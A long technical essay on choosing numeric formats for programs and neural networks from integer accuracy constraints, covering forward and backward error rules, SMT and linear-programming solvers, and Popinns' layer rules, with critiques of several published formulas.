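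In the integer analysis, 621.3 has a ufp of 9 and 14 accurate bits, while 1.287 has a ufp of 0 and 11 accurate bits. The positions for the product are −4 and −1. The product has 10 accurate bits without a carry, so its error is below 1, and nine with a carry, so its error is below 2. Most of the excess comes from the larger contribution, which grows from 0.31065 to 1 because the analysis replaces 621.3 by 1,024 and 0.0005 by 2^−10, nearly twice its size.

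The example also shows why it helps to know where an error came from. The initial error on 621.3 is 100 times as large as the one on 1.287, yet it contributes only about a fifth as much to the result. A programmer who wants a more accurate product should first make 1.287 more precise. The integer rule compares the same two contributions when it takes the maximum, but then keeps only one number. The 2002 analysis keeps the two contributions separate and can also check whether the higher-order errors are negligible.

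A bit count also loses the sign of an error. Suppose a fixed-point program rounds two values down to f fractional bits and subtracts one from the other. Each error lies between 0 and 2^−f, so their difference lies between −2^−f and 2^−f. Error intervals give this bound, while the integer rule with a carry gives one twice as large. However, intervals don't account for cancellation between errors from the same source. Goubault and Putot's more precise version accounts for this cancellation by writing the errors as affine forms, as a zonotope does for ranges.

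In return, the integer form makes it simple to choose formats. In a real-valued analysis, an unknown bit count p enters as 2^−p, so the constraints are no longer affine. The usual approach is to pick formats, compute the error and try again. Damouche and Martel cite a tool by Darulova and Kuncak that repeats its forward analysis with smaller and smaller formats, using the same one for every value. With integer constraints, the solver can find all the bit counts itself, and each value can have its own.

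An engineer can also use both methods, with the solver choosing the formats from the integer constraints and one run of a real-valued analysis then checking them. This check would catch a missing carry or a product rule that underestimates the error, and it would show how many of the chosen bits are unnecessary.

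## Working backward from the accuracy required

An engineer usually starts with a requirement, such as 10 accurate bits on a network's output, and must work out how accurate every earlier value has to be. The forward analysis can only check formats already chosen. The backward analysis goes through the operations in reverse to compute how much error each operand may have.

### Isolating the error of one operand

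Suppose z = x + y, where z must have r accurate bits and y has q. The errors add, so the error on x is

ε(x) = ε(z) − ε(y)

Write c for ufp(z). The error on z must stay below 2^(c − r + 1). Martel's 2017 rule assumes that ε(y) is positive and drops it, which leaves ε(x) < 2^(c − r + 1). The number of bits for x is then

p = ufp(x) − c + r

If 3.0 + 1.0 must have 10 accurate bits, the rule gives 1 − 2 + 10 = 9 bits for 3.0 and 0 − 2 + 10 = 8 bits for 1.0.

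For a product, the error on z is x · ε(y) + y · ε(x) + ε(x) · ε(y). Two of these terms contain ε(x), and collecting them gives

ε(x) · (y + ε(y)) = ε(z) − x · ε(y)

Replacing x by z/y and dividing isolates the error:

ε(x) = (y · ε(z) − z · ε(y)) / (y · (y + ε(y)))

The rule then bounds each factor by a power of two. With b = ufp(y), it uses y < 2^(b + 1) in the numerator and y ≥ 2^b in the denominator, and arrives at

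p = ufp(x) − max(c − b − r + 1, c − b − q)

The backward calculation is also a relation between integers. If 3.0 × 1.5 must have 10 accurate bits and 1.5 has 16, then 3.0 must have 1 − max(−7, −14) = 8 accurate bits.

Both results are too low because the derivation gives the largest error that x could have in the most favourable case, whereas a requirement must hold in the least favourable one. In the sum, 9 bits on 3.0 allow an error of almost 2^−7, which is all that 10 bits on 4.0 permit, and 8 bits on 1.0 allow the same amount again. With both operands at these counts, the sum has only 9 accurate bits. In the product, 8 bits on 3.0 allow an error of about 0.0156, which multiplying by 1.5 increases to 0.0234. Ten bits on 4.5 permit only 0.0078, so 3.0 needs 10 bits.

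Ben Khalifa's 2021 thesis defence gives a fuller formula for addition that also subtracts the rounding error of the addition itself. The formula is safe if the analyser subtracts the largest possible values of the other errors. Running the forward analysis again on the chosen counts would also expose the problem, since it gives only 8 bits for the product above.

### Why the larger count wins

For an interval, the backward analysis keeps the largest count it finds at the endpoints, because the operand must be accurate enough for every number in the interval. The forward pass keeps the smallest count instead.

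In a 2019 example by Ben Khalifa, x lies in [1, 2] and y in [3, 4], and their sum must have 25 accurate bits. The rule for addition requires 23 bits for x when x is 1.0 and 24 when it is 2.0, so x needs 24. It requires 24 bits for y when y is 3.0 and 25 when it is 4.0, so y needs 25. However, Z3 returned a solution with 25 bits for x and only 24 for y. When y is 4.0, its error alone can then be nearly 2^−21, twice what 25 accurate bits in the sum permit.

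### Three accuracies at every point

The 2017 method gives each point in the program three unknowns. The forward accuracy is what the inputs make possible, the backward accuracy is what the later code needs, and the final accuracy is what the solver chooses. They must satisfy

0 ≤ backward ≤ final ≤ forward

If 3.0 and 1.0 both start with 16 accurate bits, the 2017 forward rule gives their sum 17. If the user requires 10 bits on the sum, the solver may choose from 10 to 17 bits for the sum, 9 to 16 for 3.0 and 8 to 16 for 1.0. If the user required 20 bits, the constraints would have no solution, and the user would have to supply more accurate inputs. The number of unknowns grows quickly. Ben Khalifa's small program above, which adds two variables and states one requirement, produces 49 unknowns and 57 constraints.

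Further constraints prevent a variable's forward accuracy from rising between its assignment and its later uses, and its backward accuracy from falling on the way back from those uses to the assignment. If one later statement needs 12 bits of x and another needs 18, the assignment must provide 18. When two branches meet, each must provide the accuracy that the following code needs, because either could have run. For a loop, the value from before the loop and the value at the end of the body must both be accurate enough for the start of the next pass.

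In the version by Adjé and colleagues, a branch or loop condition adds no constraint of its own. The analysis therefore assumes that rounding never changes which path the program takes. Their pendulum program shows how this assumption can fail. It starts a clock t at zero and adds 0.1 on each pass while t < 10. In exact arithmetic, the loop stops after 100 passes. In double precision, t is then about 9.99999999999998, so the loop runs once more, which can change the pendulum's angular velocity by up to 1.96. A ReLU is also a branch, but its two sides meet at zero, so taking the wrong one produces an output error no larger than the error already in its input.

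### A choice at every operation

When a result is more accurate than necessary, the analyser can lower the accuracy of the left operand, the right operand or both. For example, if 3.0 + 1.0 requires 10 bits, the 2017 forward rule accepts either 9 bits on each operand or 10 bits on 3.0 and 8 on 1.0. It rejects 9 bits on 3.0 and 8 on 1.0, because the leading digits of the two errors would be at the same position and the rule would add a carry. Both accepted pairs use 18 bits, so the better choice depends on the rest of the program.

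With three options at each operation, 20 operations have about 3.5 billion combinations. Tools that try formats one by one have the same problem. Adjé and colleagues point out that n variables and k formats give k^n configurations, more than a trillion for 20 variables and four formats. Martel writes each choice as an "or" in the constraints and leaves the search to the solver.

For addition, this freedom comes entirely from the optimistic carry rule. With 9 bits on each operand, the errors can be nearly 2^−7 and 2^−8, which add up to nearly 1.5 times the permitted error. If the bound on one operand's error equals the permitted error, no finite accuracy on the other is enough. When all bounds are powers of two, each operand's bound must therefore be at most half the permitted error. This requires 10 bits on 3.0 and 9 on 1.0, which leaves no choice.

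### One inequality per operand

In 2021 Adjé and colleagues replaced the three unknowns by one, the number of accurate bits needed at each point. They start from the forward rule for addition, written as an inequality:

r ≤ ufp(z) − max(ufp(x) − p, ufp(y) − q) − ξ

Here ξ is the carry. Splitting the maximum as before gives one condition for each operand:

p ≥ r + ufp(x) − ufp(z) + ξ

q ≥ r + ufp(y) − ufp(z) + ξ

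For a product, their conditions are

p ≥ r + ξ − 1 and q ≥ r + ξ − 1

In the simple version, ξ is always 1. Each operand then needs the number of bits required of the result plus a known constant, regardless of the other operand's accuracy. For 3.0 + 1.0 with 10 bits required, this gives the safe pair found above, 10 and 9. The constraints no longer contain an "or", so a linear programming solver can replace the SMT solver.

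The analysis treats other functions the same way. A square root needs as many bits on its input as on its result. For functions such as sine or the logarithm, the user states how many extra bits the input needs. In the pendulum program, a 20-bit sine needs a 29-bit input. The analysis does not derive the number of extra bits, so its guarantee depends on the user setting it correctly.

A constant carry can cause a contradiction in loops that keep adding to a variable. In t = t + h, if the old and new t have the same ufp, the old one needs one bit more than the new one. But the new t becomes the old t of the next pass, so it needs at least as many bits as the old one. The contradiction reflects a real problem, since every pass can add more error and no fixed bound covers an unlimited number of passes.

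The published solutions do not satisfy the loop constraint. *Constrained Precision Tuning* (Ben Khalifa and Martel, 2022) applies the tool POP to a PID controller, a program that steers a measured quantity towards a target. The measured value m1 has 12 bits at the end of the loop body but 15 when the next pass reads it, so the bit counts hold for at most one pass. For an ordinary feedforward network, a tool can avoid this problem by writing out the loops in full, because the number of operations is fixed. This does not work for a recurrent network that reads inputs of any length.

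### Checking the rules on numbers

Adjé and colleagues illustrate the addition rule with 5.0 + 3.0, where the result must be accurate to 15 bits. The ufps of 5.0, 3.0 and 8.0 are 2, 1 and 3, so the rule requires 15 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 15 bits for 5.0 and 15 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 14 for 3.0. Each operand's error is then below 2^−12, so the errors add up to less than 2^−11, which is the error bound for 8.0 at 15 bits.

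The paper's text gives 17 bits for 5.0 because it subtracts the ufp of the other operand instead of the ufp of the result. Here the mistake only adds two unnecessary bits, but in a subtraction it can give too few bits to be safe. For 5.0 − 4.5, the stated rule gives 19 bits for 5.0, while the misprinted version gives 16.

The tool itself seems to use the stated rule. In the PID program, the first subtraction is 5.0 − 8.0, with 12 bits required on the difference. The rule gives 14 bits for 5.0 and 15 for 8.0, which are the numbers Ben Khalifa and Martel print. The misprinted version would give 12 and 14.

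The product rule fails for the earlier example of 1.4 × 1.4, because four bits on each factor are too few for a four-bit product when both errors are near their limits. Even if rounding to nearest halves those errors, the product can be off by 0.179, more than the 0.125 that four bits allow. Six bits on each factor are enough, since they limit the product's error to 0.089.

Rearranging the earlier forward rule for products, with a carry, gives a safe condition (apart from the tiny product of the two errors, which it ignores):

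p ≥ r + ufp(x) + ufp(y) − ufp(z) + 2

and the same for q. The shortfall of the published rule does not shrink at higher accuracies, because both the actual and the permitted error halve with each added bit. In a chain of products it grows, though by less than two bits per step, because relative errors add. Ten multiplications in a row can fall short by up to five bits.

The soundness proof in the 2021 paper does not reveal the problem because it works out only the addition case. The 2022 paper uses the more generous definition of accurate bits but does not correct the product rule. Its PID program computes a 13-bit product from two 12-bit factors, 9.4514 and a value that starts at −3.0. When the errors in both factors are at their limits, the product is off by about 0.021 and has only 10 accurate bits, while 13 bits permit an error of 0.0039.

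### Leaving out unnecessary carries

As the earlier example of 100 additions showed, a carry at every step can waste many bits in a long sum. Adjé and colleagues therefore offer a refined version that sets ξ to 0 when the digits of the two errors do not overlap. Let the errors have their leading digits at positions u and v, and let them be m and n digits long. They do not overlap if

u − m ≥ v or v − n ≥ u

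For example, an error with digits at positions −10 to −12 cannot produce a carry when added to one that starts at −13. The solver now also needs the lengths m and n, so each point gets a second unknown. The analysis treats constants in the program as exact and gives their errors a length of zero. This is wrong for a trained weight such as −1.06, which the machine has to round.

To turn the condition into constraints, the paper writes it as

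ξ = min(max(v − u − n, 0), max(u − v − m, 0), 1)

This formula always gives 0. The first maximum is positive only if v is larger than u, and the second only if u is larger than v, so at least one of them is zero. Reversing the signs inside both maxima makes the formula match the condition:

ξ = min(max(u − v + n, 0), max(v − u + m, 0), 1)

Ben Khalifa's thesis defence repeats the faulty formula. The tool probably uses a different formula, because the published bit counts for additions include carries. The 2022 paper contains a different mistake. It also rules out a carry when the last digit of one error is at the same position as the first digit of the other, but a carry can occur in that case, as in the binary sum 1.1 + 0.1 = 10.0. Ben Khalifa's 2019 version handled this case correctly.

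The refinement saved little in the 2021 tests. On six programs, it reduced the total number of bits by at most three percentage points more than the constant carry did. The pendulum program used 689 bits originally, 274 with the constant carry and 272 with the refinement. In the line the paper works through, the refinement removes one bit from each factor of a product, even though the rule already required too few bits for them.

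## Solving the constraints

The forward and backward rules produce some integer constraints that require a search and others that have a single best answer, which a short calculation gives.

### One addition in full

Take 3.0 + 1.0 again, with 16 accurate bits on each operand and 10 required on the sum. Call the operands x and y and the sum z, and write F, B and A for the forward, backward and final accuracy at each point. With the ufps 1, 0 and 2 filled in, the 2017 rules give:

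- Inputs: F_x = 16 and F_y = 16
- Forward rule: F_z = 2 − max(1 − F_x, 0 − F_y) − i
- Carry: (1 − F_x = 0 − F_y and i = 1) or (1 − F_x ≠ 0 − F_y and i = 0)
- Requirement: B_z = 10
- Backward rule: B_x = 1 − 2 + B_z and B_y = 0 − 2 + B_z
- Order: 0 ≤ B ≤ A ≤ F at each of x, y and z

These give F_z = 17, B_x = 9 and B_y = 8, which leaves the three final counts open. On their own they would accept 9 bits for x and 8 for y, a pair that the forward rule rejects. The final counts therefore have to obey the forward rule too:

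A_z ≤ 2 − max(1 − A_x, 0 − A_y) − k

where k is 1 if 1 − A_x = 0 − A_y, and 0 otherwise.

A set of constraints is satisfiable if some choice of integers makes all of them true. Here, A_x = 10, A_y = 8 and A_z = 10 satisfy every constraint. If 18 bits were required on z, B_z would exceed F_z and the set would be unsatisfiable.

"Unsatisfiable" means that no format meets the requirement under these rules, but a suitable format may still exist. For example, a loop might start t at zero and repeat t = t + 0.25 while t < 10. As in the earlier example of t = t + h, the rules with a constant carry have no solution. Yet every value of t is a multiple of 0.25, so a fixed-point format with four integer bits and two fractional bits stores all of them exactly.

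### How an SMT solver searches

*Improving Strategies via SMT Solving* (Gawlitza and Monniaux, 2018) describes a closely related problem, in which formulas combine linear inequalities over real numbers using "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, but solvers handle many practical cases efficiently. The problem is still NP-complete when the unknowns are integers.

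A solver such as Z3 works in two layers. The upper layer treats each inequality as a plain true-or-false statement and looks for a combination of truth values that satisfies the formula's logical structure. The lower layer checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold at once. If they can't, it returns a small group of them that conflict, and the upper layer never tries that group together again. When the lower layer finds only a fractional solution, such as A_x = 9.5, it can split the problem into A_x ≤ 9 and A_x ≥ 10.

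Suppose that z needs 10 bits and that x and y may use at most 17 between them. The forward rule requires A_x ≥ 9 + k and A_y ≥ 8 + k, and there are three cases:

- With a carry, A_x = A_y + 1. Then y needs at least 9 bits and x at least 10, a total of 19.
- Without a carry and with A_x ≥ A_y + 2, y needs at least 8 bits and x at least 10, a total of 18.
- Without a carry and with A_x ≤ A_y, both need at least 9 bits, again a total of 18.

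All three exceed 17, so the constraints are unsatisfiable. If the limit is 18, the second and third cases each give a solution. A program with n additions has up to 3^n combinations of such cases, and the solver depends on the recorded conflicts to rule out most of them without trying them.

### Finding the cheapest solution

Any solution meets the requirement, but most use more bits than necessary. Z3, as Martel used it in 2017, only decided whether a solution exists, a limitation Ben Khalifa also noted in 2019. Martel's tool therefore requires the final accuracies of all variables and intermediate results to total at most P. If a solution exists for a given P, the tool tries a smaller P, and otherwise a larger one. The search starts with P between 0 and 52 times the number of values, since 52 is the default accuracy in double precision. For 100 values, the range is 0 to 5,200, and the search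 takes about 13 calls to the solver.

An optimizing solver minimizes the total directly, so a tool needs to call it only once. Martel listed this approach as future work in 2017, and Popinns later used it.

Martel tested the 2017 version on four small programs that originally used double precision throughout. The tool reduced the total number of bits by 57% to 83%, and the analysis took very little time.

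- The linear filter computes each output from the current input, the previous input and the previous output. With 10 accurate bits required, most of its variables fit in half precision.
- The determinant of a 3×3 matrix has entries of up to 10.1, 20.1 and 5.1 in its three rows. With 10 bits required, the tool put every value in half precision.
- Horner's scheme evaluates a polynomial of degree 9. The result had to be accurate to single precision, and everything fitted in single precision except the variable that holds the running result.
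- The controller reads a sensor with 32 accurate bits. Many of its variables fitted in single precision.

An ordinary worst-case calculation does not confirm the answer for the determinant. Each of its six products can reach about 1,035 and involves five roundings, three for the inputs and two for the multiplications. In half precision, each rounding has a relative error of up to 2^−11, so the bound on the total error is about 15, even before the additions. For ten accurate bits on a range that extends to 6,212, the error must be less than 8. A finer analysis might lower the bound, but more likely the 2017 backward rules require too few bits. The savings therefore come from the smallest bit totals that those rules allow, and a sound set of rules would save somewhat less.

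Damouche and Martel ran the same analysis inside Salsa, requiring the result to have half the precision of the inputs. The input formats shrank by 60% on average, and by more when Salsa first rewrote the program to make it more accurate.

### When the constraints have a least solution

With the constant carry of the 2021 version, every constraint gives a lower bound on one unknown, either a constant or another unknown plus a constant:

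n_i ≥ c or n_i ≥ n_j + c

If two assignments satisfy all the constraints, taking the smaller of their two counts at each point gives a third assignment that also satisfies them. If a constraint requires the count at point i to exceed the count at point j, the third assignment takes its count at i from one of the original two, where it was large enough, and its count at j is no larger than in that same assignment. One solution therefore has the smallest count at every point.

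This least solution consists of integers. It can be found by starting every count at zero and repeatedly raising any count that violates a constraint to exactly the value required. The constants are integers, so the counts stay integers, and no count can rise above its value in the least solution. If the constraints have a solution, the process therefore stops at the least one. Adjé and colleagues prove this with Tarski's fixed-point theorem, for any constraints whose lower bounds never fall when other unknowns grow.

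Integer linear programming is NP-hard in general, whereas linear programming, which allows fractions, can be solved in polynomial time. Because the best solution here is an integer one anyway, Adjé and colleagues can drop the integer condition and solve the problem with GLPK, a free linear programming solver. The polynomial-time guarantee applies to interior-point methods. The older simplex method is usually fast but, as Gawlitza and Monniaux point out, can take exponential time in contrived cases.

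The least solution also makes the choice of objective unimportant, because it is best whether an engineer cares more about memory for weights or for intermediate results. It remains the best after each bit count is rounded up to the next standard format, although rounding can remove much of the saving. On arclength, a program that computes the length of a curve, the tool removed 61% of the bits when the result had to be correct to four decimal digits. Rounding reduced this saving to 43%. For twelve digits, rounding turned a 12% saving into a 17% increase, because some variables no longer fitted in double precision.

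### One backward pass

For a program without loops, even the linear programming solver is unnecessary. Each constraint bounds an operand in terms of its result, so a tool can start at the outputs and work back to the inputs. When it reaches a value, it already has the counts of all the results that use that value, and it takes the largest count that any of them requires.

Take u = x + y and z = u + x, with x = 3.0, y = 1.0 and 10 bits required on z. The ufps of x, y, u and z are 1, 0, 2 and 2. The second addition requires 10 + 2 − 2 + 1 = 11 bits for u and 10 + 1 − 2 + 1 = 10 for x. The first addition then requires 11 + 1 − 2 + 1 = 11 bits for x and 11 + 0 − 2 + 1 = 10 for y. Both additions use x, so it gets the larger count, 11. Each count is the smallest its constraints allow, so this is the least solution. Linear programming would return the same one.

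A feedforward network with its loops unrolled is such a program. The pass visits each operation once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The solver therefore does not limit the size of network the method can handle for constraints of this form. Memory could still be a problem, since storing a separate format for each of a billion products would take a lot of space.

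In a program with loops, the tool can repeat the pass until nothing changes. If the counts are still rising after as many passes as there are unknowns, some cycle of constraints requires a value to have more bits than it has, so there is no solution. Monniaux and Seidl (2026), in *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited*, prove a related result for analyses that compute bounds on program variables. For equations over integers, repeated evaluation can replace the optimization step in their method and will still terminate.

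### What still needs a search

The 2017 method has no single best solution because it allows an either-or choice. For 3.0 + 1.0, two pairs of bit counts are acceptable, but taking the smaller count for each operand gives 9 and 8 bits, which the forward rule rejects. The solver therefore has to choose between the pairs, and the choice depends on how important it is to save bits in each operand.

A lower bound on a sum of two unknown formats has the same effect. If two values must have at least 20 fractional bits between them, 12 and 8 will work, as will 8 and 12, but 8 and 8 will not. Upper bounds don't have this effect. If the hardware allows at most 16 bits for a value, or a certain total for the whole program, the tool only has to check whether the least solution stays within the limit, because if it doesn't, no other solution will.

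A maximum splits into two bounds, as in the forward rule. A lower bound of min(a, b) means "at least a or at least b", which linear programming cannot express directly, but a backward pass can still compute it because the minimum never falls when a or b grows. The refined carry is harder because giving one operand more bits can separate the two errors, remove the carry and so reduce what the other operand needs. A lower bound can then fall as another unknown grows, so the argument for a least solution no longer holds.

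### Policy iteration for the refined carry

Adjé and colleagues handle the refined carry with policy iteration, a technique that Howard introduced for control problems. In the corrected formula from the previous section, the carry is the smallest of three terms: two that measure how far the errors overlap, and the constant 1. A policy selects one of the three terms for each operation. With the selection fixed, the constraints are linear again, and the method proceeds as follows:

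1. Choose a policy, such as the constant 1 everywhere, and solve the linear program.
2. At that solution, calculate the three terms for each operation and switch to the smallest.
3. Solve again, and stop when the total number of bits no longer falls.

The old solution still satisfies the new constraints, because each newly selected term is no larger at that solution than the term it replaced. So the total never rises, and since it is a whole number, the process ends. Each of the three terms is at least as large as the true carry, so every solution along the way is safe and a user can stop early. The last solution may not have the smallest possible total, and the paper claims only "an over-approximation of an optimal solution".

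The paper's formal definition of a policy undermines this argument because, unlike the worked example, it fixes the carry itself at 0 or 1. If the errors of two operands do not overlap in the first solution, the next policy sets their carry to 0. The solver can then reduce the operands' bits until the errors overlap, while the carry stays at 0. Selecting a term avoids this problem because the term remains in the constraints and grows when the errors overlap. It has also not been proven that the refined system's solutions are integers, although Adjé and colleagues obtained integers in practice.

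On a low-pass filter with 841 variables, the analysis took about 11 seconds with repeated solving and 2 seconds or less with the constant carry. Analyzing the other five programs took between 0.3 and 1.7 seconds. In 2019 Ben Khalifa proposed combining the two approaches by using Z3's solution as the first policy.

### Bits saved and time taken

Adjé and colleagues compared linear programming with their earlier SMT version and with Precimonious, a trial-and-error tool that lowers the precision of some variables, runs the program and checks whether the result is still accurate enough. The table shows the bits saved and the time taken when the result must be correct to four decimal digits. Simpson is a numerical integration program, rotation turns a vector around an axis, and accelerometer calculates an angle of inclination.

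| Program | Linear programming | SMT with binary search | Precimonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arclength | 2,464 bits, 1.8 s | 1,488 bits, 4.7 s | 576 bits, 146.4 s |
| Simpson | 1,344 bits, 0.4 s | 896 bits, 2.9 s | 704 bits, 208.1 s |
| Rotation | 2,624 bits, 0.47 s | 1,584 bits, 1.85 s | 2,400 bits, 9.53 s |
| Accelerometer | 1,776 bits, 1.05 s | 1,488 bits, 2.6 s | no variables tuned |

Linear programming is about 2.5 to 7 times as fast as the SMT version here, and 20 to 520 times as fast as Precimonious on the three programs it could tune. Precimonious is slow because it must run the program for every combination it tries.

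The difference in bits is harder to interpret. On identical constraints, a completed binary search would reach the same minimum total as linear programming, so the extra savings must come mainly from different constraints. The faulty 2021 product rule makes the savings look larger. The tools also tuned different numbers of variables. On arclength, linear programming tuned 28, the SMT version 22 and Precimonious 9. Linear programming saved an average of 88 bits per variable there, more than a double-precision number contains, so this comparison presumably started from 128-bit formats.

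Precimonious did better on rotation at stricter requirements. For ten correct digits, it saved 2,464 bits, while the other two versions each saved 1,600. Testing can accept a format that happens to work on the inputs tried, whereas the constraints account for the worst case, in which all the errors add up. A larger saving from testing may therefore reflect a weaker guarantee.

### What has to be trusted

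The guarantee depends on the constraint generator's rules, the code that applies them, and the ranges. *A Study of the Floating-Point Tuning Behaviour on the N-body Problem* (2021) applies POP to a simulation of bodies that attract one another, and again takes the ranges from sample runs. A single statement in that program produces 17 constraints, so nobody is likely to check the generator's output by hand.

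We need to trust the solver much less, because a short program can check its solution independently. The program substitutes the bit counts into the constraints and tests each one with integer arithmetic, which takes time proportional to the number of constraints. This check also handles rounding errors from a linear programming solver that uses floating-point numbers. If the solver returns 20.9999998, the program can round it to 21 and test that.

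Such a check would expose the loop problem in the published examples. In the pendulum program, the clock t has 20 bits at the end of one pass and 21 when the next pass reads it, which breaks the rule that a value must be at least as accurate as its later uses require. The check would not expose the faulty product rule, because the solution satisfies that rule as written. Finding that kind of mistake requires an independent error analysis of the program with the chosen formats.

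Substituting a solution into the constraints cannot confirm that it uses the fewest bits, or that no solution exists. For constraints with a least solution, minimality is simple to prove. In the example with two additions, x needs 11 bits because z needs 10, u needs one more than z, and x needs at least as many as u. Every bit count in a least solution has a chain like this, which a checker can add up. With either-or choices, the proof may have to cover many cases, and the user must trust the solver or have it write out a proof for a separate program to check. Wrongly concluding that a solution is minimal wastes bits, and wrongly concluding that none exists rejects a requirement that some format could meet, but neither error makes an inaccurate format look safe.

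## Rules for network layers, with a worked example

The rules so far handle one operation at a time. The collision-avoidance network that Popinns converted has 13,305 parameters, and one run takes 13,000 multiplications and as many additions. Popinns therefore has one rule for each kind of layer. It needs only 915 unknowns for this network. These are a format for every input and every output of each layer, and one for the weights and running total of each neuron.

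### Why a layer gets one rule

A rule for the whole layer also avoids a constant carry at every addition, which could add as many as 49 bits for a neuron with 50 inputs when six are enough.

The generated code also requires all the weights of a neuron to share one format. Bachiri shows part of the C code that Popinns generates, in which a loop multiplies each of a neuron's 50 inputs by its weight and adds the product to a running total. Every pass uses the same instructions and the same shift. The 2022 tool by Benmaghnia and colleagues generates a separate line for each product, so each weight can have its own format, but the program grows with the number of weights.

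Popinns counts fractional bits instead of accurate bits, so its formulas depend on the sizes of the inputs and weights but not on the ufp of the result.

### Deriving the fully connected rule

In a fully connected layer, every neuron uses every input. The rule for such layers comes from the 2024 paper by Ben Khalifa and Martel, and Ben Khalifa's slides of 2026 give a derivation. Take a neuron that adds up n products w_j · x_j. Let f_w be the number of fractional bits of its weights, f_x that of its inputs and f_y that of its output. The derivation also needs two constants, which Bachiri defines explicitly:

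Ψ = max |x_j|, the largest input, and Ω = max |w_j|, the neuron's largest weight

Their logarithms, rounded up, are i_Ψ = ⌈log₂ Ψ⌉ and i_Ω = ⌈log₂ Ω⌉.

The error of one product has four parts. The weight's error contributes up to 2^−f_w · Ψ, the input's error up to 2^−f_x · Ω, and the product of the two errors up to 2^−(f_w + f_x). The last part comes from truncation. The exact product has f_w + f_x fractional bits and the code keeps f_w of them, so it discards at most

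2^−f_w − 2^−(f_w + f_x)

Ben Khalifa's slides print this bound with the signs reversed, which makes it negative, but an error's size cannot be negative. For example, keeping two fractional bits of the earlier product 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.1001 discards 0.0001, or 0.0625 in decimal. The bound above allows an error of up to 0.1875, while the printed one gives −0.1875. The slides contain the same mistake for shifts. Ben Khalifa later takes the logarithm of −2^−f_w, which does not exist, writes it as f_w, and drops it on the grounds that other terms cover it.

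With the correct sign, the two terms in 2^−(f_w + f_x) cancel. Summing over the n products leaves a simple condition:

n · (2^−f_w · (Ψ + 1) + 2^−f_x · Ω) ≤ 2^−f_y

The published rule ignores the "+ 1" and gives half of the permitted error to the weights and half to the inputs. Each half must stay below 2^−(f_y + 1), so

f_w ≥ f_y + i_Ψ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1

f_x ≥ f_y + i_Ω + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1

The weights and the inputs each need more bits when the other is large. The final 1 accounts for splitting the error in half. In the slides, the brackets around log₂ n look like those for rounding down, but the proof only works if the logarithm is rounded up. For 50 inputs, rounding down gives 5, and 2^5 is 32, which is less than 50.

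### Two errors that the rule leaves out

Because the rule ignores the "+ 1", it doesn't account for the error from truncating the products. The total error can then exceed 2^−f_y by a fraction of up to 2^−(i_Ψ + 1). That is under 2 percent for inputs of up to 32, but 50 percent for inputs of up to 1, and networks often scale their inputs to that range. Replacing i_Ψ by ⌈log₂(Ψ + 1)⌉ removes this excess and needs an extra bit only when Ψ is a power of two or when a power of two lies between Ψ and Ψ + 1. The formula on the slides also omits the bias. Storing a bias with f_w fractional bits adds an error of at most 2^−f_w, about as much as truncating one more product.

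The rule's larger omission is the error from the shift after the sum. In Bachiri's excerpt, the running total has 19 fractional bits, and the code shifts it right by 13 places to leave six. The shift can discard almost 2^−6, which is as much as the rule allows for the whole neuron, so the output's error can be nearly twice the stated bound. The next layer then receives a value whose error is larger than its format implies.

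To be safe, a tool can store each output with one more fractional bit than it guarantees and limit the error of the sum to 2^−(f_y + 1). This adds only one bit per layer and would support the guarantee claimed in the title of the tool's other 2024 paper, *Floating to Fixed-Point Conversion of Deep Neural Networks with Guaranteed Error Bounds*.

Bachiri calculates that this network needs 20 fractional bits to keep its safety properties, but the printed code excerpt leaves only six in the network's outputs, so they cannot represent differences smaller than 2^−6. The code may come from a run with a looser requirement.

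### The other rules

Ben Khalifa's remaining constraints are short:

| Part of the network | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Convolution | f_w ≥ f_y + i_Ψ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 |
| | f_x ≥ f_y + i_Γ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 |
| | f_x ≥ f_y − f_w + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 |
| Max-pooling | f_y ≤ f_x for every input in the window |
| Upsampling | f_y ≤ f_x for the input that the layer copies |
| Link between layers | f_x of the next layer ≤ f_y of this one |
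| Network input | f_x ≤ Θ_in |
| Network output | f_y ≥ Θ_out |

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The slides don't define n or Γ, but here n must be the number of weights in the kernel and Γ the largest of them. The rule gives a quarter of the permitted error to the weights, a quarter to the inputs and a quarter to the products of two errors, leaving a quarter unused. With the correct sign for truncation, the products of two errors cancel as before, which frees their quarter too. Together, these two quarters cover the error from truncating the products of weights and inputs whenever the largest input exceeds 1/4. Convolution layers are therefore safe up to the final shift in most cases where fully connected layers are not.

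The third convolution constraint is a lower bound on f_x + f_w, and constraints of this kind can require a search. It is used only to handle the products of two errors, so the corrected derivation does not need it.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window. If every value is off by at most e, so is the largest, and the layer needs no extra bits. Upsampling copies values, and flattening an image into a list only rearranges them. The constraints don't check whether the code implements these operations correctly. For example, Bachiri's excerpt defines a macro MAX(x, y) that returns 0 instead of y when y is larger. The collision-avoidance network has no max-pooling, so the mistake doesn't affect it, but a pooling layer that used this macro would return wrong values.

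Bachiri's example call to Popinns shows how the rules combine. The model takes an image of 16 × 16 pixels, applies a 3 × 3 kernel, and passes the resulting 196 values to a fully connected layer with six outputs, which must be accurate to 2^−8. If no pixel or weight exceeds 1, the fully connected layer needs 8 + 0 + 8 + 1 = 17 fractional bits on its inputs. The link passes this requirement to the convolution, which then needs 17 + 0 + 4 + 2 = 23 fractional bits on the pixels.

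The number of fractional bits in the network's inputs, Θ_in, can make such a requirement impossible to meet. If each pixel is a multiple of 1/256, eight fractional bits store it exactly. But setting Θ_in to 8 would make the constraints unsatisfiable, because the rule allows for an error of 2^−8 in any eight-bit value, even an exact one. For exact inputs, the user should set Θ_in higher, which amounts to adding zeros to the right of each value.

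### What the solver minimizes

Popinns asks Z3 for the solution with the smallest total number of fractional bits:

cost = Σ over layers of (Σ_j f_x,j + Σ_i f_y,i + Σ_i f_w,i)

This total does not measure memory, because it counts a value between two layers twice, as an output and as an input, and counts the format of a neuron's weights once, however many there are. In a layer with 50 inputs and 50 neurons, the 2,500 weights count as 50.

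This makes no difference for a fully connected network, because the constraints have a least solution that a single backward pass can find. Bachiri reports that Popinns needs an SMT solver because it encodes minimum and maximum operations as implications, but the minimum in this rule can be written as two plain inequalities.

### Activation functions

Popinns handles only ReLU, which adds no constraint because it never enlarges an error.

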